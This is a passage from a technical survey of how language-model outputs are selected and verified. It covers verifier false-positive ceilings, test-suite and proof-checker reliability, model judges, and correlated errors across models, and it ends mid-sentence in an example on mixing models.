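The ranges cover 4 to 64 attempts. Choosing the highest combined score was clearly better than relying on judges on mathematics, but on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, a single call to a randomly chosen judge did better than the combined score. A user who had tested only on mathematics would have chosen the wrong method for science and could not have seen the problem from the score alone. Iyengar recommends comparing selectors on a small set of questions with known answers from the task at hand.

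Such a test should compare attempts at the same problem, because best-of-n doesn't benefit from a verifier's ability to tell easier problems from harder ones. On SWE-bench Verified, a verifier gave higher scores to attempts at easier issues, which made it look better at separating right attempts from wrong ones than it was. Its A was 0.79 when Iyengar pooled attempts from all issues, but 0.75 within a single issue.

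### Choosing among written proofs

A written proof has no short answer to vote on, and a true conclusion does not show that the argument is valid. Selection therefore depends on verifiers that read the whole proof. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained such verifiers on about 20,000 proofs. They got most of the labels from three language models, keeping a proof only if all five judgments agreed. People then checked samples of each kind of proof and agreed with the labels 94.3% of the time on the kinds that passed.

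On 238 test proofs that people had graded, the smallest verifier, with 8 billion parameters, was right 76.8% of the time, and the largest, with 32 billion, was right 82.4% of the time. The smaller one rejected only 56–62% of flawed proofs, depending on the type of error. These figures imply that it accepted about 90% of correct proofs and 43% of flawed ones. If a generator's proofs were right 5% of the time, only about one in ten of the proofs it accepted would be correct.

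To test selection, Yang and colleagues collected 48 proofs for each of 18 competition problems, which annotators took about 90 hours to grade. The 8-billion-parameter verifier chose better proofs than the model it was trained from, and was competitive with commercial models acting as judges. So a verifier that misses many flawed proofs can still improve selection, because it only has to rank a correct proof above the others. But the test covered only 18 problems, and 48 attempts at each are too few to reveal errors in the most extreme scores.

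Comparing proofs with each other is an alternative to scoring them one at a time. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) describes two ways to do this. A knockout tournament among n proofs needs n − 1 comparisons, or 47 for 48 proofs. Comparing every pair is more accurate but needs n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or 1,128 for 48 proofs.

The evidence on whether comparisons beat scores is mixed. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini wrote eight proofs per problem and then judged them. Selecting a proof through either of two tournaments of comparisons worked better than using a correct-or-incorrect verdict or a score from 0 to 7, and the more thoroughly tested tournament improved accuracy by 17%. But in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a stronger scorer with richer context for grading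 beat both knockout and all-pairs tournaments at every number of proofs tested. Comparisons probably help most when the scorer is weak.

A knockout can also eliminate the right answer when few attempts are right. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) reports that a majority of its verifiers preferred the right solution to a wrong one 87.9% of the time on short-answer questions. It concludes that a right solution is unlikely to be knocked out, which is true when several attempts are right. But if only one of 16 is right, it has to win four rounds, and at that rate it wins all four only 60% of the time if the rounds are independent.

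*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system for the International Mathematical Olympiad that chooses its final proof by score. Three versions of one model mark the finalist proofs from 0 to 7, and the system chooses the proof with the highest average over 48 marks, or the shorter proof if there is a tie. If the search ends without an accepted proof, the system submits the highest-ranked one anyway. This makes sense in a contest that awards partial marks, but in research it would give a reviewer a proof that the system's own verifier had not accepted.

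## False positives: the limit an imperfect verifier sets

If a verifier sometimes accepts wrong attempts, no budget can raise the accuracy of accept-or-reject sampling above the fraction of accepted attempts that are correct.

### How the ceiling arises

For a task with solve rate p and a verifier with true-positive rate t and false-positive rate f, the chance that an attempt is right and the verifier accepts it is a = p·t. The chance that the verifier accepts an attempt, right or wrong, is s = p·t + (1 − p)·f.

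The system submits a right answer at attempt k if the verifier rejects the first k − 1 attempts and then accepts a right one, which has probability (1 − s)^(k−1) · a. Adding these probabilities for the first N attempts gives

P(success within N attempts) = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor, a/s, is the precision, which does not depend on N. The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of the N attempts, and it approaches 1 as N grows. Iyengar proves the same formula for a selector that generates all N attempts and then picks one at random from those that pass.

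For the earlier example of a verifier that accepts 90% of right attempts and 10% of wrong ones, the formula gives:

| Attempts | Solve rate 30% | Solve rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 69% | 17% |
| 10 | 78% | 25% |
| 20 | 79% | 31% |
| No limit | 79% | 32% |

On the harder task, coverage passes 99% after 90 attempts, far above the 32% ceiling.

The ceiling is easier to work with as odds. Among accepted attempts,

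right : wrong = p/(1 − p) × t/f

The verifier multiplies the generator's odds by t/f, which is 9 in the example. A 99% ceiling requires odds of 99 to 1. With a 30% solve rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.4%. With a 5% solve rate, it would have to fall to about 0.05%, which means accepting only one wrong attempt in 2,000. Accepting more of the right attempts helps much less. At a 30% solve rate, raising the true-positive rate from 90% to 100% lifts the ceiling from 79% to 81%, while halving the false-positive rate lifts it to 89%.

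When false positives are rare and the budget is small, the ceiling hardly matters. Iyengar shows that the loss is at most N·f, the number of attempts times the false-positive rate, compared with a verifier that accepts the same share of right attempts and no wrong ones. With 20 attempts and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the loss is at most two percentage points.

In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) compared real test suites with artificial verifiers that rejected 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of a small model's wrong solutions to difficult programming problems. Larger sampling budgets helped mainly when the verifier was strong.

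*NOVA* (2026) extends the argument to systems that search for new knowledge and build on the results they accept. Once such a system has found the easier results, new correct ones become rare, and a false-positive rate that was harmless at first can cause it to accept more wrong results than new correct ones. If one attempt in 1,000 is a new correct result and nearly all the others are wrong, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the newly accepted results wrong. Those errors then influence later attempts, so the system may keep reproducing them.

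### When a weak model can never catch up

Stroebl and colleagues, whose 2024 paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, measured this limit on accuracy on two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the verifier and the much larger sets of tests in HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to judge which programs were actually correct. For each model, they used at least 200 attempts per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem, leaving out problems with faulty tests. They then calculated how often a program that passed the original tests also passed the extended ones, which is the accuracy the model would reach with unlimited attempts.

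A weak model can't match a single attempt by a strong one if

P(strong model is right) > P(weak model is right, given that its program passes)

If 80% of a weak model's programs that pass the tests are correct, then no number of attempts will let it match a strong model that solves 85% of problems in one attempt without running any tests. In the experiment, some of the weaker models stayed below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy for this reason.

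Poor tests on some problems caused most of the gap. On 70 of 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of 321 MBPP problems, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed the tests were correct, and the weaker models were at a larger disadvantage on these problems. With better tests, the same models would have had a higher ceiling, so the result doesn't show that weak models can never catch up.

Software engineers faced this problem before language models wrote code. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews older systems that searched through many possible changes to a faulty program and stopped at one that passed the program's tests. In an analysis of two of these systems, there were orders of magnitude more wrong patches that passed the tests than correct ones. Enlarging the search space could reduce the number of correct repairs, because the search was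 more likely to reach a wrong passing patch first.

### When a wrong answer costs more than no answer

The ceiling treats a wrong answer and no answer as equally bad. In practice, a hidden bug may do far more harm than an unsolved task. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave 1 point for a right answer and 0 for no answer, and subtracted 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points for a wrong answer. They allowed a model up to 200 attempts at each HumanEval problem, stopped at the first program that passed, and ignored the cost of computing.

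With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models plotted. With a high enough penalty, it was zero, so the model was not worth using.

If every task has the same solve rate, the expected reward per accepted answer is the same at every attempt, so more attempts always help or always hurt, depending on the penalty. The formula above therefore gives no best limit on the number of attempts. In the running example with a 30% solve rate, the break-even penalty is 3.9.

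The best limit arises because tasks differ in difficulty. In an appendix, Stroebl and colleagues give a simple model with figures measured for Llama-3.1-8B. It solves an easy task 87% of the time and a hard one 13% of the time, and 58% of tasks are easy. The tests accept every right program and 25% of wrong ones. After one rejection, the chance that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%, and after two it is 97%. The first program to pass is right 84% of the time if it was the first attempt, 58% if it was the second, and 42% if it was the third. Adding up the outcomes gives:

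| Limit on attempts | Right | Wrong | No answer | Reward, penalty 1 | Reward, penalty 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 33% | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 64% | 17% | 18% | 0.47 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 67% | 21% | 12% | 0.46 | −0.17 |
| 5 | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.44 | −0.31 |
| None | 72% | 28% | 0% | 0.43 | −0.42 |

With no penalty, more attempts always help. The best limit is two attempts with a penalty of 1 and one attempt with a penalty of 4, and with a penalty above about 5 it is better not to try.

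In the real data, the best limit on attempts also depended on the model. As the number of attempts grew, the share of wrong programs among those that passed rose steeply for Llama-3.1-70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, so their best limit was much higher when the penalty was low. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

They also found that false positives were worse code in other ways. They had asked the models to follow naming conventions, keep lines short and add comments. On every measure and for every model, programs that passed only the original tests followed these instructions less well than programs that also passed the extended tests. Many of the false positives they read by hand contained logical errors. One was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests missed this because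 they contained only whole numbers. Others mishandled an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs.

### Why stronger models' mistakes are harder to catch

Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models have a higher share of wrong programs among their accepted attempts. The false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong attempts that the verifier accepts, is instead higher for stronger models. In October 2026, Iyengar calculated from the released HumanEval programs that the original tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of wrong programs by GPT-4o. Ranking 17 models by false-positive rate gave almost the same order as ranking them by solve rate (a rank correlation of 0.97), and the correlation was 0.95 across ten models on MBPP. Iyengar describes this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, although their main plots show the share of passing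 programs that are right.

Both patterns can hold at once. Suppose the two models solve 85% and 10% of problems (round numbers for illustration), and the tests accept every right program. Out of 1,000 attempts:

| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 850 | 100 |
| Wrong | 150 | 900 |
| Wrong but accepted | 47 | 14 |
| Share of wrong attempts accepted | 31% | 1.5% |
| Share of accepted attempts that are wrong | 5% | 12% |

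The strong model's wrong programs are probably more plausible. They may fail only in unusual cases that the tests leave out, while a weak model's wrong programs often fail on ordinary inputs. Measuring a test suite's false-positive rate on a weak model's programs will therefore underestimate the rate for a better model.

With verifiers that give scores, the effect seems to come from the pass mark. Iyengar compared the scores that 19 reward models gave to answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. At a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 accepted wrong answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 more often than those from the 8-billion-parameter version. But when he set the pass mark separately for each generator, so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did, which is what chance would give.

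The reward models were scoring the stronger generator's answers higher whether they were right or wrong. Suppose one generator's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 2 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. A pass mark of 0.72 accepts 90% of the right answers and 24% of the wrong ones. If a stronger generator's scores are all half a point higher, the same pass mark accepts 96% of its right answers and 41% of its wrong ones. Raising the pass mark by half a point restores the original rates, because the gap between the mean scores for right and wrong answers hasn't changed. A pass-or-fail test suite has no pass mark to raise, so the only remedy is to change the tests.

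### Proof checkers

Proof checkers accept less wrong work than other verifiers. Their remaining weakness is that the formal statement may not match the intended theorem. Suppose a translation into formal language accidentally requires a number to be both greater than 2 and less than 1. No such number exists, so any conclusion about it follows logically, and the checker will accept a proof of the theorem's conclusion or of its opposite. More attempts do not help, because they all start from the same faulty statement. If 3% of statements have errors like this, the success rate cannot exceed 97%. These errors may be more common among accepted proofs of hard theorems, because a statement that an error has made trivial is much easier to prove than the intended one.

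A person therefore still has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses. This is much less work than reading the proof, which may be hundreds of times longer, but the reader must understand what the theorem is supposed to mean.

### Measured objectives

Some tasks have a measurable goal, such as making a program faster or predicting unseen data more accurately. When a program can calculate the result exactly, such as by counting the points in a geometric construction, the check is about as safe as a proof check. But most measurements contain noise, so a useless change will sometimes look like an improvement.

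*The Certainty Bound* (2026) works out the ceiling for statistical significance tests, where the false-positive rate is the significance level, α. If a share π of the tested ideas are true, precision is at most

π / (π + α(1 − π))

At the usual 5% significance level, at most 69% of positive results are correct if 10% of the tested ideas are true, and at most 17% if 1% are true. A larger sample makes the test more likely to detect a true effect but cannot raise these limits. The paper uses the 10% case to describe psychology before its recent reforms.

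Measured objectives rank second because the user can choose the false-positive rate. At a rate of 0.1%, the 69% limit becomes 99%. Testing every apparent improvement again on fresh data also lowers the rate. Two independent tests at the 5% level let through one useless idea in 400 and raise the limit to 98%. For automated research, which can produce thousands of ideas, a second test takes few resources compared with a person's time. Neither method helps if the measurement is a poor stand-in for the real goal.

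### Test suites

Test suites vary widely in how often they pass wrong solutions. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) checked tests from programming contests, whose organisers write them to catch wrong solutions. It took 216 patches that passed these tests but differed from the reference solution, and submitted them to the full hidden tests of LeetCode, a programming site. Only four (1.9%) failed. Another study it cites found a rate of 6.5% in a sample of 101.

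Tests from ordinary software projects are less reliable as verifiers. Developers usually write them to check one particular change, so they may miss mistakes in a different one. An earlier study cited by *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) found that 7.8% of passing patches from three systems on SWE-bench Verified were wrong. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests, which rejected 19.8% of passing patches from the top 30 agents (2,184 of 11,041). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the agent dropped to fifth place.

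If the stronger tests are right, that agent failed on 37.8% of the issues, and its wrong patch passed the original tests on 16.6% of all issues. The original tests therefore accepted about 44% of its wrong patches. This is consistent with Iyengar's finding for GPT-4o and suggests that a test suite good enough for a weak agent can be a poor verifier for a strong one.

Some of the rejected patches may be defensible, though. One issue was a request to change how Django, a web framework, passes a password to the PostgreSQL database. The reference patch converted the password to text first. Twenty-five patches left this out and passed the original tests, but failed a new test in which the password was not text. Engineers could reasonably disagree about whether that is a bug, because it depends on whether anyone should be able to set such a password.

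The newer SWE-Bench Pro has harder tasks, but its tests have similar faults. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken. Many had tests that were too strict or descriptions that left out a requirement. Tests that let incomplete fixes pass were the main fault in 4.1% of tasks according to AI agents supervised by a researcher, and in 9.4% according to software engineers, five of whom reviewed each flagged task. OpenAI, which had recommended the benchmark earlier that year, withdrew its recommendation.

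VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported in May 2026 on an audit by the company Datacurve that measured both kinds of error in two benchmarks, SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE. A model judged whether agents' patches solved 30 tasks from each. SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected right ones 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE. The sample is small and the judge can be wrong, but a gap this large suggests that careful test writing greatly reduces both kinds of error.

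A user with a new bug often has no suitable tests, so the agent has to write them. Stroebl and colleagues left open how well model-written tests would work as verifiers. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has since measured this on 619 tasks with 82,579 patches, using the official tests to determine which patches were right. Tests by GPT-5.6-sol rejected 88.6% of wrong patches but accepted only 50.2% of right ones. Tests by Claude Opus 4.8 rejected fewer wrong patches (74.1%) but accepted more right ones (76.5%). With the best configuration, only 9.2% of tasks got tests that both reproduced the original bug and judged every patch correctly.

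One of the GPT-5.6-sol tests made both errors. It was for a bug that stopped a web server from starting when a setting listed several network addresses. The test ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests checked, so it accepted a patch that the official tests rejected. It also required an error message when the setting was empty, which nobody had asked for, so it rejected a patch that the official tests accepted.

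The software that runs the tests can also be at fault. Wu and colleagues describe an early experiment on repairing PHP, a programming language, in which the test software relied partly on the program being repaired to check the results.

### Model judges

Language models acting as judges can assess work that no program can test, but they accept more wrong work than any other kind of verifier. In data that Iyengar analysed, a judge picked at random from eight accepted 93.1% of right answers on MATH-500 and 50.7% of wrong ones. Those judges were older models, but the smallest proof verifier that Yang, Wang and colleagues trained in 2026 also accepted about 43% of flawed proofs. Asking several judges about the same attempt doesn't always help, because most of them may accept the same persuasive mistake.

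These rates allow a rough comparison of the ceilings:

| Verifier | Right accepted | Wrong accepted | Ceiling, 30% solve rate | Ceiling, 5% solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker, correct statement | nearly all | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Significance test at 5%, very large sample | 100% | 5% | 90% | 51% |
| DeepSWE's tests | 98.9% | 0.3% | 99% | 95% |
| SWE-Bench Pro's tests | 76% | 8.5% | 79% | 32% |
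| Tests by GPT-5.6-sol | 50.2% | 11.4% | 65% | 19% |
| Judges on MATH-500 | 93.1% | 50.7% | 44% | 9% |

The rates come from different tasks and generators, so small differences mean little. The 11.4% is an upper limit because it includes test runs that gave no clear result. SWE-Bench Pro's tests have the same ceilings as the running example because their ratio t/f is also about 9. The table shows that the order is only a tendency, since well-written tests can do better than a loose significance test.

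### Ways to raise the ceiling

The ceiling is fixed only while the generator and verifier stay the same. The most direct response to the pessimistic results is to write stronger tests, which Yu and colleagues did in two stages. First, a model wrote tests for the parts of the program that the reference patch affected but the old tests missed. Then a model wrote subtly wrong patches that passed all the tests so far, and wrote more tests to catch them. This strengthened the tests for half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

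*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) builds new tests from real attempts. Models from two families searched for wrong patches among those that had passed, and confirmed each one with an input on which it failed. Those inputs became 493 new tests for 143 tasks. The researchers kept a new test only if the reference patch and every patch not labelled wrong passed it. Two of them then checked 15 of the supposedly wrong patches without seeing the verdicts. One judged 10 of them wrong and the other judged 12 wrong, so even this careful method probably rejects some good patches.

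When attempts take little compute, stricter tests can be worthwhile even if they reject some correct work. Suppose they lower the true-positive rate in the running example from 90% to 60%, and the false-positive rate from 10% to 2%. With a 30% solve rate, the ceiling rises from 79% to 93%, and the average number of attempts until the tests accept one rises from three to five. But with a fixed budget, strict tests can reduce the number of correct repairs, as Wu and colleagues point out. And if the tests check for a detail that the task never mentioned, they may reject every correct attempt, and more sampling won't help.

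False rejections do more damage when a verifier judges unfinished work. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) had verifiers score partial solutions and continued only the most promising ones. On school mathematics, one such search had coverage over 20 percentage points higher than plain sampling when each method produced one complete solution, but about 5 points lower when each produced 32. The verifier had sometimes discarded every partial solution that could have led to the right answer, which can't happen when it judges only finished attempts.

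Another option is to require several verifiers to accept an attempt. If two verifiers each accept 90% of right attempts and 10% of wrong ones, and their errors are independent, both accept 81% of right attempts and only 1% of wrong ones. With a 30% solve rate, the ceiling rises to 97%. If the second verifier instead accepts half of the wrong attempts that the first accepts, the ceiling rises only to 87%. The verifiers should therefore be of different kinds. A model that has misunderstood a bug report may write both a wrong patch and a test that checks for the wrong behaviour, as Wu and colleagues warn. Tests that someone wrote before seeing the patch, or a measurement of the program's behaviour in use, are less likely to reflect that misunderstanding.

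A system can also abstain. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right one does good, submitting an answer makes sense only when its chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). This threshold is 50% for c = 1, 80% for c = 4 and 89% for c = 8. The number of rejected attempts helps to estimate the chance, because a task with several rejections is probably hard. In the two-difficulty model, 84% of submitted answers are right if the system stops after one attempt, compared with 72% if it continues until something passes. Stopping early leaves more tasks unanswered, and these then need a person or a better model.

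Improving the generator also raises the ceiling, which depends on the solve rate as well as the verifier. Yoshiyama and colleagues propose a method in which a model writes practice problems related to the one it has to solve, along with tests for them, and trains on those problems before trying the original again. This raised the share of correct attempts on difficult programming problems by 35 percentage points, without a verifier for the original problem. However, it barely helped on problems the model had solved less than 10% of the time, where false positives do the most harm.

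## Correlated failures: when attempts, models and judges err together

Extra votes, models or verifiers improve reliability only if they tend to be wrong on different tasks. Language models tend to be wrong on the same tasks, so a large panel may do only slightly better than its best member.

### Error correlation and the effective number of votes

Suppose two judges are wrong with probabilities p₁ and p₂. If their errors are independent, both are wrong with probability p₁p₂. The *error correlation*, ρ, measures how far the true figure departs from that:

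P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

Two judges that are each wrong on 30% of tasks are both wrong on 9% of tasks if the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0, 17% if ρ = 0.4, and 30% if ρ = 1.

The correlation also determines how much a larger panel helps. Count each judge's error as 1 for wrong and 0 for right, and let v be its variance. If there are n judges and every pair has correlation ρ, the share of the panel that is wrong has variance

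(n·v + n(n − 1)·ρ·v) / n² = v · (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With m independent judges, the variance would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of votes*:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

| Error correlation | 3 votes | 9 votes | 100 votes | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.391 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
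| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The third row comes from a panel of nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave them 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The right answer was the majority label of 100 human annotators. The average error correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges counted as 2.18 effective votes.

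All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs (5.1%). If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. On 29 of the 51, they all chose the same wrong label, so 9% of the panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. On two similar sets of questions, the panel did worse than its best judge, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

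Ambiguity doesn't explain much of the result, though some of these errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. On a different task, picking the better of two responses, it had 1.99. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation. Keeping only the best judge from each developer left 1.93 effective votes, and the two most correlated judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies.

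### Independently written programs

Software engineers ran into this problem decades earlier. In *N-version programming*, first proposed in 1978, several teams write a program from the same specification. All the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the majority output. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) explains that the cost of writing everything several times mostly limited the method to safety-critical systems, and that people are experimenting with it again because language models can write programs cheaply.

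N-version programming assumes that programs written independently will fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, using 27 versions of one program prepared at two universities. The engineering writer Jack Ganssle reports that each version went through a million tests, and quotes their conclusion that the assumption of independence "does not hold" for this problem. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) describes the individual versions as extremely reliable, but more than one version failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*,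 accusing these critics of misdescribing the experiment.

The teams need not have copied from each other or learned the same bad habits. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already published a theory in which joint failures arise without any contact between teams. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on input x. Two teams that work separately both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

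P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the value we would expect if failures were independent. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard, so uneven difficulty is enough to make teams that work independently fail together.

Suppose each program fails on one input in 1,000 on average, but all the failures fall within 1% of the inputs, where each program fails 10% of the time. Then:

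| Event | If failures were independent | With uneven difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One program fails | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two programs fail together | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| A two-out-of-three vote fails | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 3,600 |

The error correlation in this example is only 0.1, yet joint failures are a hundred times more common than they would be if errors were independent. Voting still cuts the failure rate to less than a third. But it would raise the failure rate on any input where θ is above one half, so Eckhardt and Lee give a condition for when several versions are better than one.

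Debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off.

### Random errors and shared misconceptions

The same algebra applies to repeated attempts by one model, with θ(x) as the chance that an attempt at task x is wrong. Attempts at a single task are independent, but over a whole set of tasks their errors have correlation

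ρ = variance of θ / (θ̄ · (1 − θ̄))

where θ̄ is the mean of θ. If a model solves every task 90% of the time, ρ is 0 and every attempt counts as a full vote. If it always solves 90% of the tasks and never solves the rest, ρ is 1, and a thousand attempts are worth one.

Some errors are random, such as a slip in a calculation or an unlucky choice of method, and the next attempt will probably go differently. Others are misconceptions, as when the model has learned a theorem without one of its conditions or misreads a term in the question. A new attempt uses the same parameters and prompt, so it will probably repeat the misconception. Taking more votes averages out the random errors and leaves the model's most common answer, even when that answer comes from a misconception.

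A panel of different models has the same problem to the extent that they share misconceptions. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculate how much error remains for yes-or-no questions. They give each model j a hidden score on each question,

Z_j = √ρ · U + √(1 − ρ) · ξ_j

where U is common to all the models, ξ_j is particular to one of them, and both follow a standard normal distribution. The model is wrong if its score falls below a threshold, which depends on its accuracy, α. As the panel grows, the ξ terms average out, but U does not. If U is low enough, most of the models are wrong together, and even the best rule for combining their answers has an error rate that approaches

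Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are each right 80% of the time, unlimited votes leave 3% of answers wrong at ρ = 0.2, 12% at ρ = 0.5 and 17% at ρ = 0.8. (This ρ is the correlation between hidden scores, which is higher than the correlation between the errors themselves.)

### How often different models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured shared mistakes in more than 350 models. They took multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards and, for each pair of models, looked only at the questions that both had got wrong:

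| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The last column assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting. Exam writers usually include one that is more tempting than the rest, and two people who both missed the question would often choose it too. Agreement above chance therefore doesn't prove that the models' shared mistakes come from common training data, though these mistakes affect a majority vote in the same way whatever their cause.

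Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did models built on the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more when wrong, even after allowing for company. On Helm, a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5 points more agreement, compared with about 2 points for sharing a company. This may be because better models no longer make the easy, scattered mistakes, so the questions they still miss mostly have a persuasive wrong answer. Some of the agreement may also come from faulty answer keys, which mark two models wrong when both give the same correct answer.

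Shared mistakes also distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, with its answers as the key for marking other models, wrong answers that matched the key counted as correct. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the judge. Stronger models scored lower than they should have, because their right answers were marked wrong wherever the key was wrong.

### The co-failure rate

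The *co-failure rate*, β, is the share of questions on which every model in a pool is wrong. Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses it to limit what any combination can achieve. A majority vote returns one of the models' answers, and so does a router, which sends each question to the model it expects to do best. If none of the answers is right, neither method can return a right one. Accuracy therefore can't exceed 1 − β, which is the coverage of the pool with one attempt per model. (A system that writes a new answer after reading the others is not subject to this limit.)

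Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On 330 problems from the MATH-500 set, all 67 models failed on the same 17, a co-failure rate of 5.2%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%, because there were so few cases. The best single model scored 83.6%, so perfect selection among the models' answers could have added 11.2 points.

People deciding whether to combine models usually look at the average correlation between pairs. A standard statistical model based on that average predicts a co-failure rate of 2.1%, or about 7 problems instead of the actual 17. Using each pair's own correlation raises the prediction only to 2.3%. The shortfall appears only with more than two models and grows with the size of the pool.

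No better formula could close the gap in general, because pairwise correlations do not determine the co-failure rate. Chen proves this for any pool of three or more models. A small example shows why. Two sets of questions each have four equal parts, and models A, B and C fail as follows:

| Part | Wrong on the first set | Wrong on the second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
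| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

On both sets, each model is wrong half the time and each pair is wrong together a quarter of the time, so every error correlation is zero. But the co-failure rate is 0% on the first set and 25% on the second, and a majority vote is right on 25% of the first set and 75% of the second. The effective number of votes is three in both cases, so it is a poor guide to a vote's accuracy unless the errors follow a regular pattern.

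Chen's explanation for the excess is a small group of questions that defeat every model. If such questions make up a share π of the total, and on the rest each of m models fails independently with probability a, then

β = π + (1 − π) · a^m

With π = 5% and a = 20%, the co-failure rate is 8.8% for two models and 5.03% for five, and it stays above 5% however many models are added. Problems with wrong answer keys would produce a floor like this, and a few of the 17 could be such problems.

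How often every model fails on the same question depends heavily on the question's format. On each of 130 multiple-choice science questions from GPQA-Diamond, at least one of 52 models was right. Chen then removed the answer options and had five model judges mark the written replies. Every model was now wrong on 10 of the 79 questions with complete results (12.7%). With four options, some model in a large pool will probably pick the right one by luck. Research problems seldom come with options, so multiple-choice benchmarks probably make large pools look safer than they would be in research. On 63 hard programming problems, which also have no options, all 18 models tested failed on the same five.

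Even with a low co-failure rate, a system still has to identify the right model for each question. On a mix of easier benchmarks, a perfect router could have scored 4.4 points higher than the best of 15 models. One trained router achieved about 9% of that gain, which was indistinguishable from zero, and two stronger routers did worse than always using the best model. GPT-5-mini, given a description of each model's strengths, sent every question to the best single model.

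### What mixing models buys

In repeated sampling, a second generator helps most if it can solve problems the first one can't. Iyengar added attempts by Gemma-7B to those of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 MATH problems. Mixing the models raised the success rate by 1.6 points, compared with the 5 points expected if they had failed independently. Their solve rates on individual problems had a correlation of 0.80, and on 38 of the problems, each model succeeded in less than 5% of its attempts.

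Iyengar proves that shifting some attempts to a second model raises coverage if that model is better on the tasks that the first still fails. Its average accuracy can be lower. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard. Model A solves easy tasks 80% of the time and hard ones 1% of the time, while model B solves them 50% and 5% of the time. With one attempt, A is clearly better, at 40.5% against 27.5%. With 20 attempts per task, coverage is:

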